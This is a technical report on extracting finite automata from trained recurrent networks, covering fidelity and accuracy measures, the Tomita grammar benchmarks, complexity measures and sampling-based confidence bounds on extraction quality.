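# Benchmarks and fidelity measures for extracting finite automata from trained neural networks

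## Finite automata, trained networks and the three comparisons

Automaton extraction replaces a trained neural network with a small finite automaton that gives the same answers. A network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, and nobody can read a rule directly from them. A small finite automaton is a diagram of states and arrows that a person can draw on paper, and efficient algorithms can determine whether two such diagrams describe the same behaviour. Researchers have been extracting automata from networks since the early 1990s, most often from networks trained on seven small artificial languages called the Tomita grammars. An extracted automaton has to be checked against both the network it came from and the language the researchers were trying to teach that network.

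### Strings, languages and machines

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. With the alphabet {0, 1}, the sequences 0, 0110 and 111 are strings, and so is the empty string, which has no symbols. A language here is any set of strings, whether or not they mean anything. For example, the set of all strings with an odd number of 1s is an infinite language.

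A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol. It begins in a fixed start state, and each state has exactly one arrow to a next state for every symbol. Some states are accepting. The machine accepts a string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. For example, the parity machine accepts binary strings with an odd number of 1s, using only two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches states on a 1, stays put on a 0, and accepts only in "odd". On 0110 it passes through even, even, odd, even, even, and rejects. It works on strings of any length because its only memory is its current state.

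A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its strings. Many simple-looking languages are not regular. The usual example is balanced parentheses. A DFA would have to keep track of how many brackets are still open, and that number has no upper limit, but a DFA has only finitely many states.

Two DFAs are equivalent if they accept exactly the same strings, even if they look quite different. For example, a DFA for parity could have six states, three of them copies of "even". Every regular language has a smallest DFA, called the minimal DFA, which is unique up to the names of its states. This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) uses as the standard for what an extraction should recover. Two beginnings of strings, such as 11 and 0 for parity, are interchangeable if adding the same ending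 to both always puts both in the language or both outside it. A DFA can use the same state for interchangeable beginnings, and the minimal DFA has exactly one state for each group of them. Parity has two such groups, so its minimal DFA has two states.

Authors differ on whether to count a sink state, which is a rejecting state that the machine can't leave. For example, the machine for the language of strings with exactly one 1 starts in a rejecting state, moves to an accepting state at the first 1, and moves to a sink state at the second, so it has three states if the sink is counted and two if not. In this report, the minimal DFA is complete, meaning that every state has a transition for every symbol, so the sink counts.

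### How a network becomes an acceptor

A recurrent neural network also reads a string one symbol at a time. Its memory, the hidden state, is a list of real numbers, often fifty or several hundred. At each step the network computes a new list from the old list and the incoming symbol, h′ = g(h, x), using the same function g and the same weights every time. After the last symbol, a small classifier uses the final list to accept or reject the string. A recurrent network with such a classifier is called an acceptor network. To train one, researchers generate strings, label them with a known DFA (the target automaton), and adjust the weights until the network's outputs fit those labels.

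Marzouk defines DFAs and recurrent networks in the same way, as a set of states, a start state, a rule for moving between states and a rule for reading an output off a state. A DFA has finitely many states, while the states of a recurrent network form a continuous space of vectors. Extraction is therefore a search for a finite machine inside the network, or at least close to it. Such a machine is not guaranteed to exist because, as Marzouk points out, a network trained on a regular language need not itself accept a regular language.

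A network trained on parity can develop into a finite machine. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on every bit string up to length ten, and treated each distinct hidden vector as a state. Early in training the states formed a tree, with a separate state for each string, which amounts to memorising. The states then merged until the tree became a finite machine, and at that point the network generalised to strings longer than those in training, in tests of up to 10,000 symbols. The final machine had many more than two states, but the extra ones were redundant, and a standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to the parity machine. With too little training data or too large initial weights, the states never merged. Those networks still fitted every training string, but labelled strings of length 100 no better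 than chance.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, do not carry a single state forward from symbol to symbol, and their correspondence with automata is less clear. In a small transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found merging in the attention pattern but not in the hidden layer. Most of the extraction literature concerns recurrent networks.

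### Two ways to extract a DFA

The older family of methods works from the network's hidden states. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. The method runs the network on many strings and saves the hidden vector after every symbol. It then sorts the vectors into k groups with a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, and treats each cluster as a state. For each cluster and symbol, it records which cluster the network moves to next. Vectors in one cluster do not always move to the same place, so the method keeps only the most frequent transition. Finally, it minimises the automaton. The method assumes that a well-trained network keeps its hidden vectors in separate clusters, one or more for each state of the target, and the experimenter has to choose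 k beforehand. The earliest versions instead cut every hidden dimension into equal intervals, which fails on networks of modern size because two intervals in each of fifty dimensions give 2^50 cells. Keeping only the most frequent transition can also remove odd behaviour that the network shows on a few rare paths, which makes the automaton more regular than the network.

The other family works from the network's labels. It is based on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown regular language from a "teacher". The teacher can tell L* whether a given string is in the language and whether a proposed DFA is correct, and it returns a string on which an incorrect DFA fails. For the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, L* needs only five labels to build the two-state DFA. It begins with the empty string, which is rejected, and tries each one-symbol extension.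 The string 0 is also rejected, so it needs no new state, but 1 is accepted, so it needs one. Extending 1 gives 10, which is accepted, and 11, which is rejected, and both fit existing states. L* then submits the DFA for checking. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove that L* never needs more of these checks than the minimal DFA has states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses a trained network as the teacher. Labelling a string is easy for the network, but checking a whole DFA against it is hard because there are infinitely many strings to compare. The method therefore compares the DFA with a coarse partition of the network's hidden states and refines the partition when it proves too crude. Any counterexample this search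 returns is a real disagreement between the DFA and the network, but finding none does not prove that the two are equivalent.

*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) lists state merging alongside clustering and L* as an extraction method. State merging builds a tree of the strings the network has processed, then merges the tree's states to form a DFA.

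### Three objects, three comparisons

Every such study involves a target language, a network trained on it, and an extracted automaton. A paper may report any of the three pairwise comparisons between them.

Comparing the network with the target measures how well training went and does not involve extraction. A network can score highly on this comparison without having learned the target. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it labelled all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. They soon found through their search that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

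Comparing the automaton with the target language gives its accuracy, the share of test strings it labels correctly. Low accuracy may result from the training or the extraction. Comparing the automaton with the network gives its fidelity, the share of test strings on which the two agree, and only this score isolates the extraction from the training. Papers use these terms differently. For example, Weiss and colleagues label their tables "accuracy" when they compare the extracted DFA with the network, which is fidelity as defined here.

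A small example with invented network labels shows how the three comparisons differ. The target is parity (accept strings with an odd number of 1s), the extracted automaton is the three-state machine that accepts strings with exactly one 1, and the test set is all eight binary strings of length three.

| String | Target | Network | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |
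| 001 | accept | accept | accept |
| 010 | accept | accept | accept |
| 011 | reject | accept | reject |
| 100 | accept | reject | accept |
| 101 | reject | reject | reject |
| 110 | reject | reject | reject |
| 111 | accept | accept | reject |

The network is wrong on 011 and 100, so it matches the target on six of the eight strings. The automaton is wrong only on 111, so its accuracy is seven of eight. The automaton and the network disagree on all three of those strings, so fidelity is five of eight. The automaton is therefore more accurate than the network but a rather poor description of it.

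With only two possible labels, the automaton and the network disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong. So accuracy alone does not determine fidelity. An automaton whose only mistake was on 011, where the network is wrong too, would also have an accuracy of seven of eight, and its fidelity would be seven of eight.

Neither number is a good guide to strings outside the table. "Exactly one 1" looks close to parity on strings of length three, but the two languages agree on only 522 of the 1,024 strings of length ten.

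### Which score to want

Changing the automaton's label on 111 to "accept" raises both fidelity and accuracy, because the network is right about that string. Changing its label on 100 to "reject" raises fidelity from five to six but lowers accuracy from seven to six, because the network is wrong about that one. Zhou (2004) named this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma in *Rule Extraction*. When the network makes an error, the extracted rules lose accuracy if they copy it and lose fidelity if they correct it. Rules with perfect fidelity can therefore be no more accurate than the network.

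Zhou argued that rule extraction should aim for either accuracy or fidelity, not both. People who use a network as a tool for finding good rules should care about accuracy and welcome an automaton that improves on the network. People who want to know how a particular network behaves, usually because they will go on using it, should care only about fidelity. For them, an automaton that outperforms the network is a problem because it misrepresents how the network works. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) makes the same argument for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and adds that a substitute that generalises better than the original agent can hide that agent's limitations.

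The separation is right in principle but easy to overlook in practice. Wang and colleagues, in the verification paper, propose that where nobody knows the target automaton, an extracted one could be used to check whether the network has mislabelled a string. They also say that the extracted automaton must be faithful to its network. These aims conflict, because a perfectly faithful automaton repeats every mistake the network makes and so exposes none of them. To catch errors, an automaton has to be more accurate than the network, at least on the strings in question.

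Experimental design can also affect the scores. Marzouk extracted automata from networks that scored above 85 per cent on test strings. An automaton that recovered the target language exactly would disagree with a network near that threshold on about one test string in seven. It would count as a success under a measure of target recovery, but its fidelity to the network would be imperfect.

At the other extreme, the scores can be identical. If the network and the automaton both label every test string correctly, they agree on all of them, so fidelity must be 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues met this problem in the verification paper. To make the fidelity test informative, they flipped the labels of four training strings, two accepted and two rejected, and retrained the networks on the altered data.

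Measuring accuracy in the full sense also requires a known target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) write in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* that the Tomita grammars are popular partly because the correct DFA is available for each of them, while for real data it may be unclear whether any DFA describes the data.

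## The seven Tomita grammars

Most extraction studies take their target automata from Tomita (1982), *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing*, which tested a search program and did not involve neural networks. The program received strings to accept and strings to reject, and had to build an automaton that fitted both lists. Tomita wrote the lists with seven simple languages over the alphabet {0, 1} in mind, and these languages became the benchmark.

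According to *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* (Pollack, 1991), Tomita's hill-climbing program started from a random automaton and made random changes, such as adding, deleting or moving an arrow, or switching a state between accepting and rejecting. It kept a change only if it improved a score, which at first was the number of listed strings the automaton rightly accepted minus the number it wrongly accepted. Once the automaton was correct on both lists, the program tried to shrink it without introducing errors. Tomita also found the smallest automaton for each language by exhaustive search and confirmed that the program could reach it.

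### From search problem to network benchmark

In the early 1990s several groups trained recurrent networks on the same problems. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues argued that formal grammars are a natural benchmark because strings can have any length and the result hardly depends on how the experimenter encodes the input. Their networks were second-order, meaning that each new hidden value depends on products of an old hidden value and an input symbol, much as a DFA's next state depends on its current state and the input symbol. In *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), Giles, Miller and colleagues described a way to generate training strings that Wang and colleagues followed in their 2018 comparative study.

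Pollack chose Tomita's published lists because researchers who write their own training data can be tempted to keep adjusting it until their method works. Even so, his network kept accepting a string that it should have rejected for grammar 2, so he added two more rejected strings to the list to correct this.

Tomita's lists were very short. The one for grammar 3 had thirteen accepted strings, counting the empty string, and twelve rejected ones, and many languages fit those 25 labels. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained five small networks on each list and tested them on all 2,047 binary strings of up to ten symbols. Two networks classified every test string correctly for grammar 1 and two did so for grammar 2, but none did for the other five grammars. One network fitted the grammar 3 list almost exactly but classified only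 78 per cent of the test strings correctly. When Watrous and Kuhn instead trained on a random tenth of the 2,047 strings for grammar 4, one network in five became perfect and three others scored above 99 per cent. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, trained on Tomita's lists again and found that the networks for grammars 2, 3 and 7 did not appear to settle into finite machines, even after 10,000 passes through the data.

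Pollack attributed the difficulty to Tomita's "arbitrary and impoverished data sets" rather than to the languages. Later researchers kept the languages but stopped using Tomita's lists of example strings. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained on more than a third of the strings they generated for grammars 3 to 6. The modern benchmark is therefore much easier than Tomita's original task, in which a program had to guess a language from about twenty examples.

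### The seven languages

The examples in this table come from Tomita's lists, which Pollack reprinted. The state counts are for the minimal complete DFA, including the sink, and the last column shows how many of the 1,024 binary strings of length ten the DFA accepts.

| Grammar | Accepted strings | Accepted example | Rejected example | States | Accepted at length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 111 | 110 | 2 | 1 |
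| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 1010 | 101 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | No odd run of 0s anywhere after an odd run of 1s | 100100 | 1001000 | 5 | 274 |
| 4 | No 000 | 0010 | 0001 | 4 | 504 |
| 5 | Even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 0101 | 0001 | 4 | 512 |
| 6 | Number of 1s minus number of 0s is a multiple of 3 | 10111 | 101 | 3 | 342 |
| 7 | A block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty | 0101 | 1010 | 5 | 176 |

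A run is a stretch of identical symbols that is as long as possible, so 1001000 has the runs 1, 00, 1 and 000. All seven grammars accept the empty string.

A string of length ten satisfies grammar 6 if it has two, five or eight 1s, which gives 45 + 252 + 45 = 342 strings. At the same length, grammar 7 allows up to four runs of identical symbols if the string begins with 0 (130 strings) and up to three if it begins with 1 (46 strings). Grammars 1 and 2 accept very few strings of any length, so almost any string drawn at random is rejected, which matters a great deal for testing.

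### Why the state counts differ

Blair and Pollack list the sizes of Tomita's minimal automata as 2, 3, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 5, the same as in the table. Weiss and colleagues also give five states as the largest size. Without the sink, the sizes are 1, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4, so the largest is four. Grammar 7, for instance, needs one state for each of its four blocks, plus a sink for strings that start a fifth. Grammars 5 and 6 have no sink, because any string can be extended to an accepted one, so their sizes don't change.

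Wang and colleagues give a range of three to six states, which neither convention produces, and they draw the machine for grammar 1 with only two. The range is probably different because they end every string with a special stop symbol. A DFA that reads this symbol needs one extra accepting state, which it enters only at the stop, and grammars 5 and 6 then need a sink as well. With these additions, the smallest machine has three states and the largest have six, which matches their range.

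The same difference of one state seems to affect descriptions of Tomita's program. Watrous and Kuhn write that it searched automata with up to eight states, while Pollack describes nine-state automata and mentions that Tomita built in a trap state (another name for a sink) that the program could not change. So saying that an extracted automaton has "the right number of states" means little unless the researchers state how they count.

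### Two languages called grammar 3

Published definitions of grammar 3 do not all describe the same language. Watrous and Kuhn define it as "no odd-length 0-string anywhere after an odd-length 1-string". Wang and colleagues say that an even run of 0s must follow every odd run of 1s, which most readers would apply only to the next run of 0s.

The shortest string that separates the two readings is 100110, whose runs are 1, 00, 11 and 0. The "directly followed" reading accepts it because its only odd run of 1s is directly followed by an even run of 0s. The "anywhere after" reading rejects it because the last 0 is an odd run that comes after that odd run of 1s.

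Tomita's training data show that he meant the "anywhere after" rule. He rejected 0111001101 and 11011100110, which both satisfy the "directly followed" rule. Weiss and colleagues' regular expression also rejects a string that satisfies the "directly followed" rule, 100110. Watrous and Kuhn count 652 accepted strings of length ten or less, which is correct for the "anywhere after" rule, whereas the "directly followed" rule gives 716.

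The mix-up cannot be detected from the number of states, because both languages have five-state minimal DFAs. The two DFAs differ only in the transition they take on reading a 1 after an odd run of 1s and then an even run of 0s. The DFA for Tomita's language stays in the same state, since every later run of 0s must still be even. The other DFA moves to the state for a new odd run of 1s, and a second 1 takes it back to the start state, where runs of 0s can have any length.

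At length ten, the "directly followed" language contains 312 strings and the other contains 274, so they differ on 38 of the 1,024 possible strings, or a little under 4 per cent. An extraction that recovered one language perfectly would appear slightly inaccurate when tested against labels from the other. Results for grammar 3 from different research groups are comparable only if the groups labelled their strings by the same rule.

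The other discrepancies are easier to resolve. Giles and colleagues describe grammar 4 as rejecting strings with more than three 0s in a row, but they also call it a four-state grammar, and the language they describe would need five states. Tomita lists 000 itself as rejected. For grammar 5, Watrous and Kuhn take a string two symbols at a time and require the number of 01 and 10 pairs to be even. For strings of even length, this is equivalent to requiring an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, because 00 and 11 leave both parities alone while 01 and 10 each change both. Strings of odd length can't have an even number of each symbol, and Tomita lists them as rejected. The pairs must not overlap, because counting overlapping pairs would accept 010, which is on Tomita's rejected list.

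### Entropy and edit distance

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain why extraction goes better on some of these grammars than on others, and proposed two measures of a grammar's complexity. For the one they call entropy, imagine all 2^N strings of length N in a random order, and count how often the label changes from one string to the next. If m of the strings are accepted, the expected number of changes is

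E = 2m(2^N − m) / 2^N.

The entropy at length N is log₂(E) / N, and the entropy of the grammar is the limit as N grows. This entropy depends only on how many strings the grammar accepts at each length. It is 0 if that number grows like a polynomial in N (grammars 1, 2 and 7), log₂ b if it grows like b^N for some b between 1 and 2 (grammars 3 and 4), and 1 if the accepted strings remain a fixed share of all strings (grammars 5 and 6).

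Grammar 1 accepts one string of each length. At length ten, E is 2 × 1 × 1,023 / 1,024, or almost exactly 2, and the entropy is about 1/10. At length N the entropy is about 1/N, which approaches 0 as N grows.

For grammar 4, every accepted string of three or more symbols is a shorter accepted string followed by 1, 10 or 100. The number of accepted strings of each such length is therefore the sum of the numbers for the previous three lengths, as in 504 = 274 + 149 + 81. The ratio of successive numbers approaches about 1.839, so the entropy is log₂ 1.839, or about 0.88.

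Grammar 5 accepts half of all strings of even length, since an even number of 1s then guarantees an even number of 0s. At length ten, E is 2 × 512 × 512 / 1,024 = 512 = 2^9, so the entropy is 9/10. At any even length N, the entropy is 1 − 1/N, which approaches 1 as N grows. Grammar 5 accepts no strings of odd length, so Wang and colleagues define the entropy with an upper limit, which the odd lengths don't affect.

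Wang and colleagues appear to have used the "directly followed" version of grammar 3, since they report an entropy of 0.88 and entropy depends only on these counts. At length 14, that language contains 3,056 strings and has an entropy of 0.88, while Tomita's contains 2,295 and has an entropy of 0.85. Both versions belong in the middle class.

Their other measure, the average edit distance, is based on the fewest symbols one has to flip to change a string's label. They average this number separately over the accepted and the rejected strings, then take the mean of the two averages. For grammar 1 at length ten, the only accepted string is one flip from rejection, while a rejected string needs a flip for each of its 0s, about five on average, so the distance is 3.00. It grows without limit as strings get longer. For grammar 5 at even lengths, flipping any symbol changes the label, so the distance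 is exactly 1. Grammar 4 falls between them, with a distance of 1.16 at length ten and 1.22 at length 14.

Wang and colleagues say that edit distance gives the same three classes: infinite for grammars 1, 2 and 7, greater than 1 for grammars 3 and 4, and 1 for grammars 5 and 6. This is only loosely true. For grammar 4, a long random string contains many separate stretches of 000, and each needs its own flip, about one for every 14 symbols. The limit is therefore infinite for grammar 4, and also for grammar 3. The distance grows more slowly for these two grammars than for grammar 1, so it separates the first two classes at a given length but not in the limit.

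Entropy has the opposite weakness, because its classes can be misleading at the string lengths people use. At length 8, grammar 7 has an entropy of 0.86, slightly above grammar 6 at 0.85, although they belong to opposite extremes of the classification. Grammar 7's entropy approaches 0 as length grows, but it is still about 0.18 at length 100, and Wang and colleagues used strings of at most 16 symbols for this grammar.

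A more serious problem is that neither measure reflects how much a machine has to remember. Consider the language of all strings that begin with 1. It contains half the strings of every length, so its entropy is 1, and flipping the first symbol always changes the label, so its edit distance is 1. Both measures therefore rate it as complex as grammars 5 and 6, although a machine can classify any string after reading one symbol. Wang and colleagues argue that grammar 5 is hard because a flip at any position changes the label, so a network has to account for every symbol. That is plausible, but their edit distance only measures whether some flip changes the label, not how many do.

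Difficulty also depends on the learner. Tomita's hill-climber needed 2,052 mutations for grammar 3 and 1,768 for grammar 5, but only 277 for grammar 6 and 134 for grammar 2. Pollack's network failed on grammar 6 in all ten training runs and on grammar 2 in eight of ten, but it learned the grammar 5 list in eight. These figures come from Tomita's short lists and partly reflect those lists, but they give little support to a single ranking from easy to hard.

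### Which grammars count

The grammars can also be divided by whether their languages are star-free. A regular language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols using concatenation, "or", "and" and "not", without the star that means "repeat any number of times". Equivalently, its minimal DFA has no counter, meaning that if the DFA reads the same block of symbols repeatedly, the state it reaches after each repetition eventually stops changing.

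Grammars 1, 2, 4 and 7 are star-free. Grammar 2 is usually written (10)*, but it can be defined without a star as the set of strings that are either empty or begin with 1, end with 0, and contain neither 00 nor 11. Grammar 7 can also be defined without a star, because it rejects exactly the strings that contain 1, 0, 1, 0 in that order, adjacent or not.

Grammars 3, 5 and 6 are not star-free. On a long run of 1s, the machines for grammars 3 and 5 alternate between two states to track whether its length is odd or even, and the machine for grammar 6 cycles through three. The entropy classes don't match this division, because the middle class contains both grammar 3 and grammar 4, which is star-free. *MLRegTest* (2023), a benchmark for learning regular languages, uses a finer classification of this kind, based on the logic needed to define each language.

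### Testing architectures

Researchers also use the Tomita grammars to compare network designs without extracting automata. Pollack's table of training runs was an early example. Later theoretical work has compared second-order networks, under limits on weights and computation time, with plain recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which learned gates control how much of the old hidden state survives each step. These comparisons measure how well each network recognises the target languages.

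With plenty of training data, networks can learn the Tomita grammars almost perfectly, which leaves little room to compare architectures by accuracy. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU network on each grammar and tested the networks on held-out strings of up to 28 symbols. Six of the seven scored 100 per cent, and the one trained on grammar 6 scored 99.94 per cent. To tell good architectures apart on these languages, experimenters have to make the task harder, for instance with much longer strings or far fewer training examples.

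An architecture that learns the grammars easily is not always good for extraction. In the comparative study by Wang and colleagues, GRUs and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs, an older gated design) reached perfect training accuracy much faster than the other networks. On grammar 5, however, clustering the hidden states of GRUs and LSTMs gave much worse automata than clustering those of second-order networks.

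## What agreement on sampled strings establishes

A fidelity score usually measures agreement on a sample of strings, but the extracted automaton and the network also label infinitely many strings outside it. How well the score generalizes to those strings depends on the sample's size and, even more, on how it was chosen.

### The older criteria

In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed four criteria for judging rules extracted from neural networks of any kind: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou calls rules consistent if different training sessions produce rules that classify the test examples in the same way, and comprehensible if there are few rules with few conditions each. For an automaton, the natural equivalent of comprehensibility is a small number of states. Zhou recommended using both consistency and comprehensibility whether researchers are after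 accuracy or fidelity.

Mayr (2019) notes in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* that Jacobsson's 2005 review of extraction from recurrent networks uses the same scheme. Jacobsson found that several studies had reported accurate automata, sometimes more accurate than the networks, but none had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. Most of the networks had learned their tasks well, and the two scores hardly differ when that happens. Few studies had looked at consistency.

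Repeated extractions from the same network can produce different automata. Mayr ran the same extraction method 20 times on an LSTM that had learned its target badly and got six different DFAs with 11 to 13 states. Another badly trained LSTM gave eleven different DFAs with 4 to 27 states. Only the random strings that the method used to check its proposed DFAs changed between runs. A paper that reports a single run could present any one of these DFAs as the automaton extracted from the network.

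### Formulas for the scores

Wang and colleagues, in the verification paper, give formulas for three scores. For each string x in a test set X, let y(x) be the target's label, f(x) the network's label and r(x) the extracted automaton's label. In slightly simpler notation than theirs,

accuracy = (number of x in X with r(x) = y(x)) / |X|

fidelity = (number of x in X with r(x) = f(x)) / |X|

success rate = (number of runs with accuracy 1) / T

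where |X| is the number of test strings and T is the number of extraction runs.

Wang and colleagues describe the success rate as the share of runs that extract a DFA identical to the target, but their formula is weaker because it counts every DFA that scores 100 per cent on a finite test set. For grammar 4 (no 000), for example, their test strings had at most 12 symbols. A 14-state machine can classify all of these correctly and still wrongly accept every string in which at least ten symbols follow the first 000. It would count as a success, although it is wrong about almost all long strings. They could have avoided this problem by using a standard algorithm to check whether the target and the extracted automaton are equivalent, since both are DFAs, but a comparison with a network usually has to rely on samples.

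### What a clean sample proves

Suppose that the automaton and the network disagree on a random string with probability p. The probability that they agree on n independent strings is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability is less than δ. So an experimenter who finds no disagreement among n strings can conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that

p ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

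For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. A sample of 300 strings with no disagreements therefore limits the disagreement rate to 1 per cent, and a sample of 3,000 with none limits it to 0.1 per cent. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent loosens the limit for 300 strings only to 1.5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, an automaton whose disagreement rate exceeds the limit will pass the test at most one time in 20. The confidence level is not the probability that a particular automaton is within the limit.

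The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible strings, so it works for any network that can label a string. However, the experimenter must choose the automaton before drawing the test strings. Wang and colleagues extracted 130 DFAs for each network and grammar by combining ten random starting values of the hidden state with 13 choices for the number of clusters. They reported averages and success rates over all 130. If they had picked one DFA for its clean score on 300 strings, the 1 per cent limit would no longer hold, because any of the 130 could have passed by luck. Dividing δ by 130 corrects for this and raises the limit to 2.6 per cent.

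Mayr also derives a limit for samples with some disagreements. If k of the n strings show a disagreement, then the other n − k strings form a clean group. There are C(n, k) possible groups of that size, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of n, and allowing for all of them gives

p ≤ (ln C(n, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k).

With three disagreements among 300 strings, the observed fidelity is 99 per cent, and this formula gives an upper bound of 6.2 per cent on the true disagreement rate. The formula is simple but loose, and an exact binomial calculation gives a bound of about 2.6 per cent.

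### Repeated checks during learning

In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, Mayr and Yovine (2018) replaced the equivalence check in L* with random sampling. Whenever L* proposes a DFA, their method compares the DFA's labels with the network's on random strings, and returns the DFA if it finds no counterexample. This follows Valiant's (1984) framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

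L* may need many checks, and each one gives a bad DFA another chance to pass. If every check had a 5 per cent chance of passing a bad DFA, the chance that one of 20 checks would do so could be as high as 64 per cent. The method therefore makes each check stricter than the one before. Check number i gets an error allowance of δ/2^i, and these allowances add up to no more than δ over any number of checks. To keep the disagreement rate below ε, check number i needs

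r = (i ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

strings, rounded up. With ε and δ both 0.05, the values Mayr used, the first check takes 74 strings and the tenth takes 199.

The network's language may not be regular, in which case L* might never produce a DFA that passes a check. Mayr therefore stopped L* when the DFA had too many states or when L* needed labels for strings that were too long. The last DFA from such a run has failed its check, but the formula for samples with disagreements still gives a limit on its disagreement with the network. Every run on the LSTM that gave six different DFAs stopped this way, but the measured disagreement was below 5 per cent. For the other LSTM, it was above 5 per cent for all eleven DFAs.

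A DFA that passes a check on sampled strings can still be wrong. Zuurmond (2024), in *Probably Approximately Correct Automata Extraction from Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM to accept strings of letters and the digits 1 to 5 only if the digits, ignoring the letters, read 12345. The extraction allowed 1 per cent disagreement at 95 per cent confidence. The first run returned a DFA that went back to its start state after a wrong digit instead of rejecting the string. This mistake affected 24 of the 8,928 test strings, or 0.27 per cent, well within the allowed disagreement. A random sample of 300 strings would miss a mistake of that size about 45 per cent of the time. In 200 further runs, the DFA matched the intended language 119 times.

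Zuurmond then raised the confidence to 99 per cent, and the mistake disappeared from all runs. This is a larger improvement than the formula predicts. The stricter setting adds only 161 strings to each check, which would catch a mistake of this size only about one time in three.

Zuurmond also trained a network on palindromes, which no DFA can recognise. L* stopped after 96 checks, the last of which used 6,954 strings. The DFAs extracted for this network were mostly right about short strings but rejected most longer strings, including palindromes.

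### The guarantee depends on the test distribution

The argument for the limit holds for any test distribution, but p is a probability under the distribution the experimenter used. A sample with no disagreements gives no guarantee for strings drawn from a different distribution.

A one-state DFA that rejects every string captures nothing about the target, and its accuracy is the share of test strings that the target rejects. The table shows its accuracy on uniformly random strings of three lengths, and on test sets in which the target accepts half the strings.

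| Grammar | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 50 | Balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 50% |
| 7 | 82.8% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 50% |
| 6 | 66.6% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 78.7% | 98.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |

If a network has learned the target perfectly, these are also the DFA's fidelity scores. On grammar 1 at length ten, the DFA would agree with the network on all 300 sampled strings about three times in four. The limit is still correct, because the two disagree on only one string in 1,024. A uniform sample contains few or none of the strings that distinguish grammar 1 from the empty language. The scores also depend on string length. On grammar 4, a DFA that rejects everything scores only slightly above 50% at length ten but nearly 100% at length 50, because a long random string almost always contains 000.

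Balancing the classes removes this advantage because the score becomes the average of the accuracy on accepted strings and the accuracy on rejected strings, so rejecting everything scores 50 per cent. But a language like grammar 1 has only one accepted string of each length, so a balanced test set is either very small or full of repeats. Zuurmond's test sets normally had 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings for every length up to 50. For the language of strings containing only the letter a, the test set had one accepted and one rejected string per length, or 100 strings in total.

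In the comparative study, Wang and colleagues increased the share of accepted strings in the training sets for grammars 1, 2 and 7, but they do not describe doing the same for the test sets. On grammar 2, the DFAs extracted from an Elman network (the plain recurrent design) had an average accuracy close to 100 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of them scored exactly 100. If rejected strings made up nearly all of the test set, an accuracy close to 100 per cent would be easy to reach, which may help explain this result.

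### Near misses and string length

A test with balanced classes can still be too easy, because random rejected strings tend to be obviously wrong. For grammar 1, a random rejected string of length ten has about five 0s. A DFA that checks only whether the first five symbols are 1s accepts the one correct string of length ten and wrongly accepts 31 of the 1,023 others, so its balanced accuracy is 98.5 per cent. If the random rejected strings are replaced with near misses, the ten strings that differ from 1111111111 in one symbol, the DFA wrongly accepts the five whose 0 is in the second half, and its balanced accuracy falls to 75 per cent.

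Hard negatives are strings that the target rejects but that closely resemble strings it accepts. They are easy to make by changing one symbol in an accepted string and keeping the result if the target rejects it. Hard negatives lower the score of a DFA that relies on a rough shortcut, but they aren't typical strings, so a test set should also contain random ones.

The verification paper by Wang and colleagues tests instead whether a network's label changes when a small edit leaves the true label unchanged. They took strings of 200 symbols that the network and the target DFA labelled alike, and made every possible one-symbol edit. They left out grammars 1, 2, 5 and 6 because almost any edit to an accepted string there changes its true label. The test therefore does not show whether a network changes its label when it should. On grammar 3, the Elman network failed for about 96 per cent of the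 accepted strings, and the other four network types failed for none. All five types had learned the short training strings well, but when Wang and colleagues varied the length from 100 to 200 symbols, they found that the Elman network did not generalise to long strings.

Long strings can lower fidelity even if the extraction went well. If the network departs from the target language on long strings and the DFA doesn't, each of the network's errors counts as a disagreement. A fidelity score for strings of up to 15 symbols is therefore no substitute for one measured on strings of 200 symbols.

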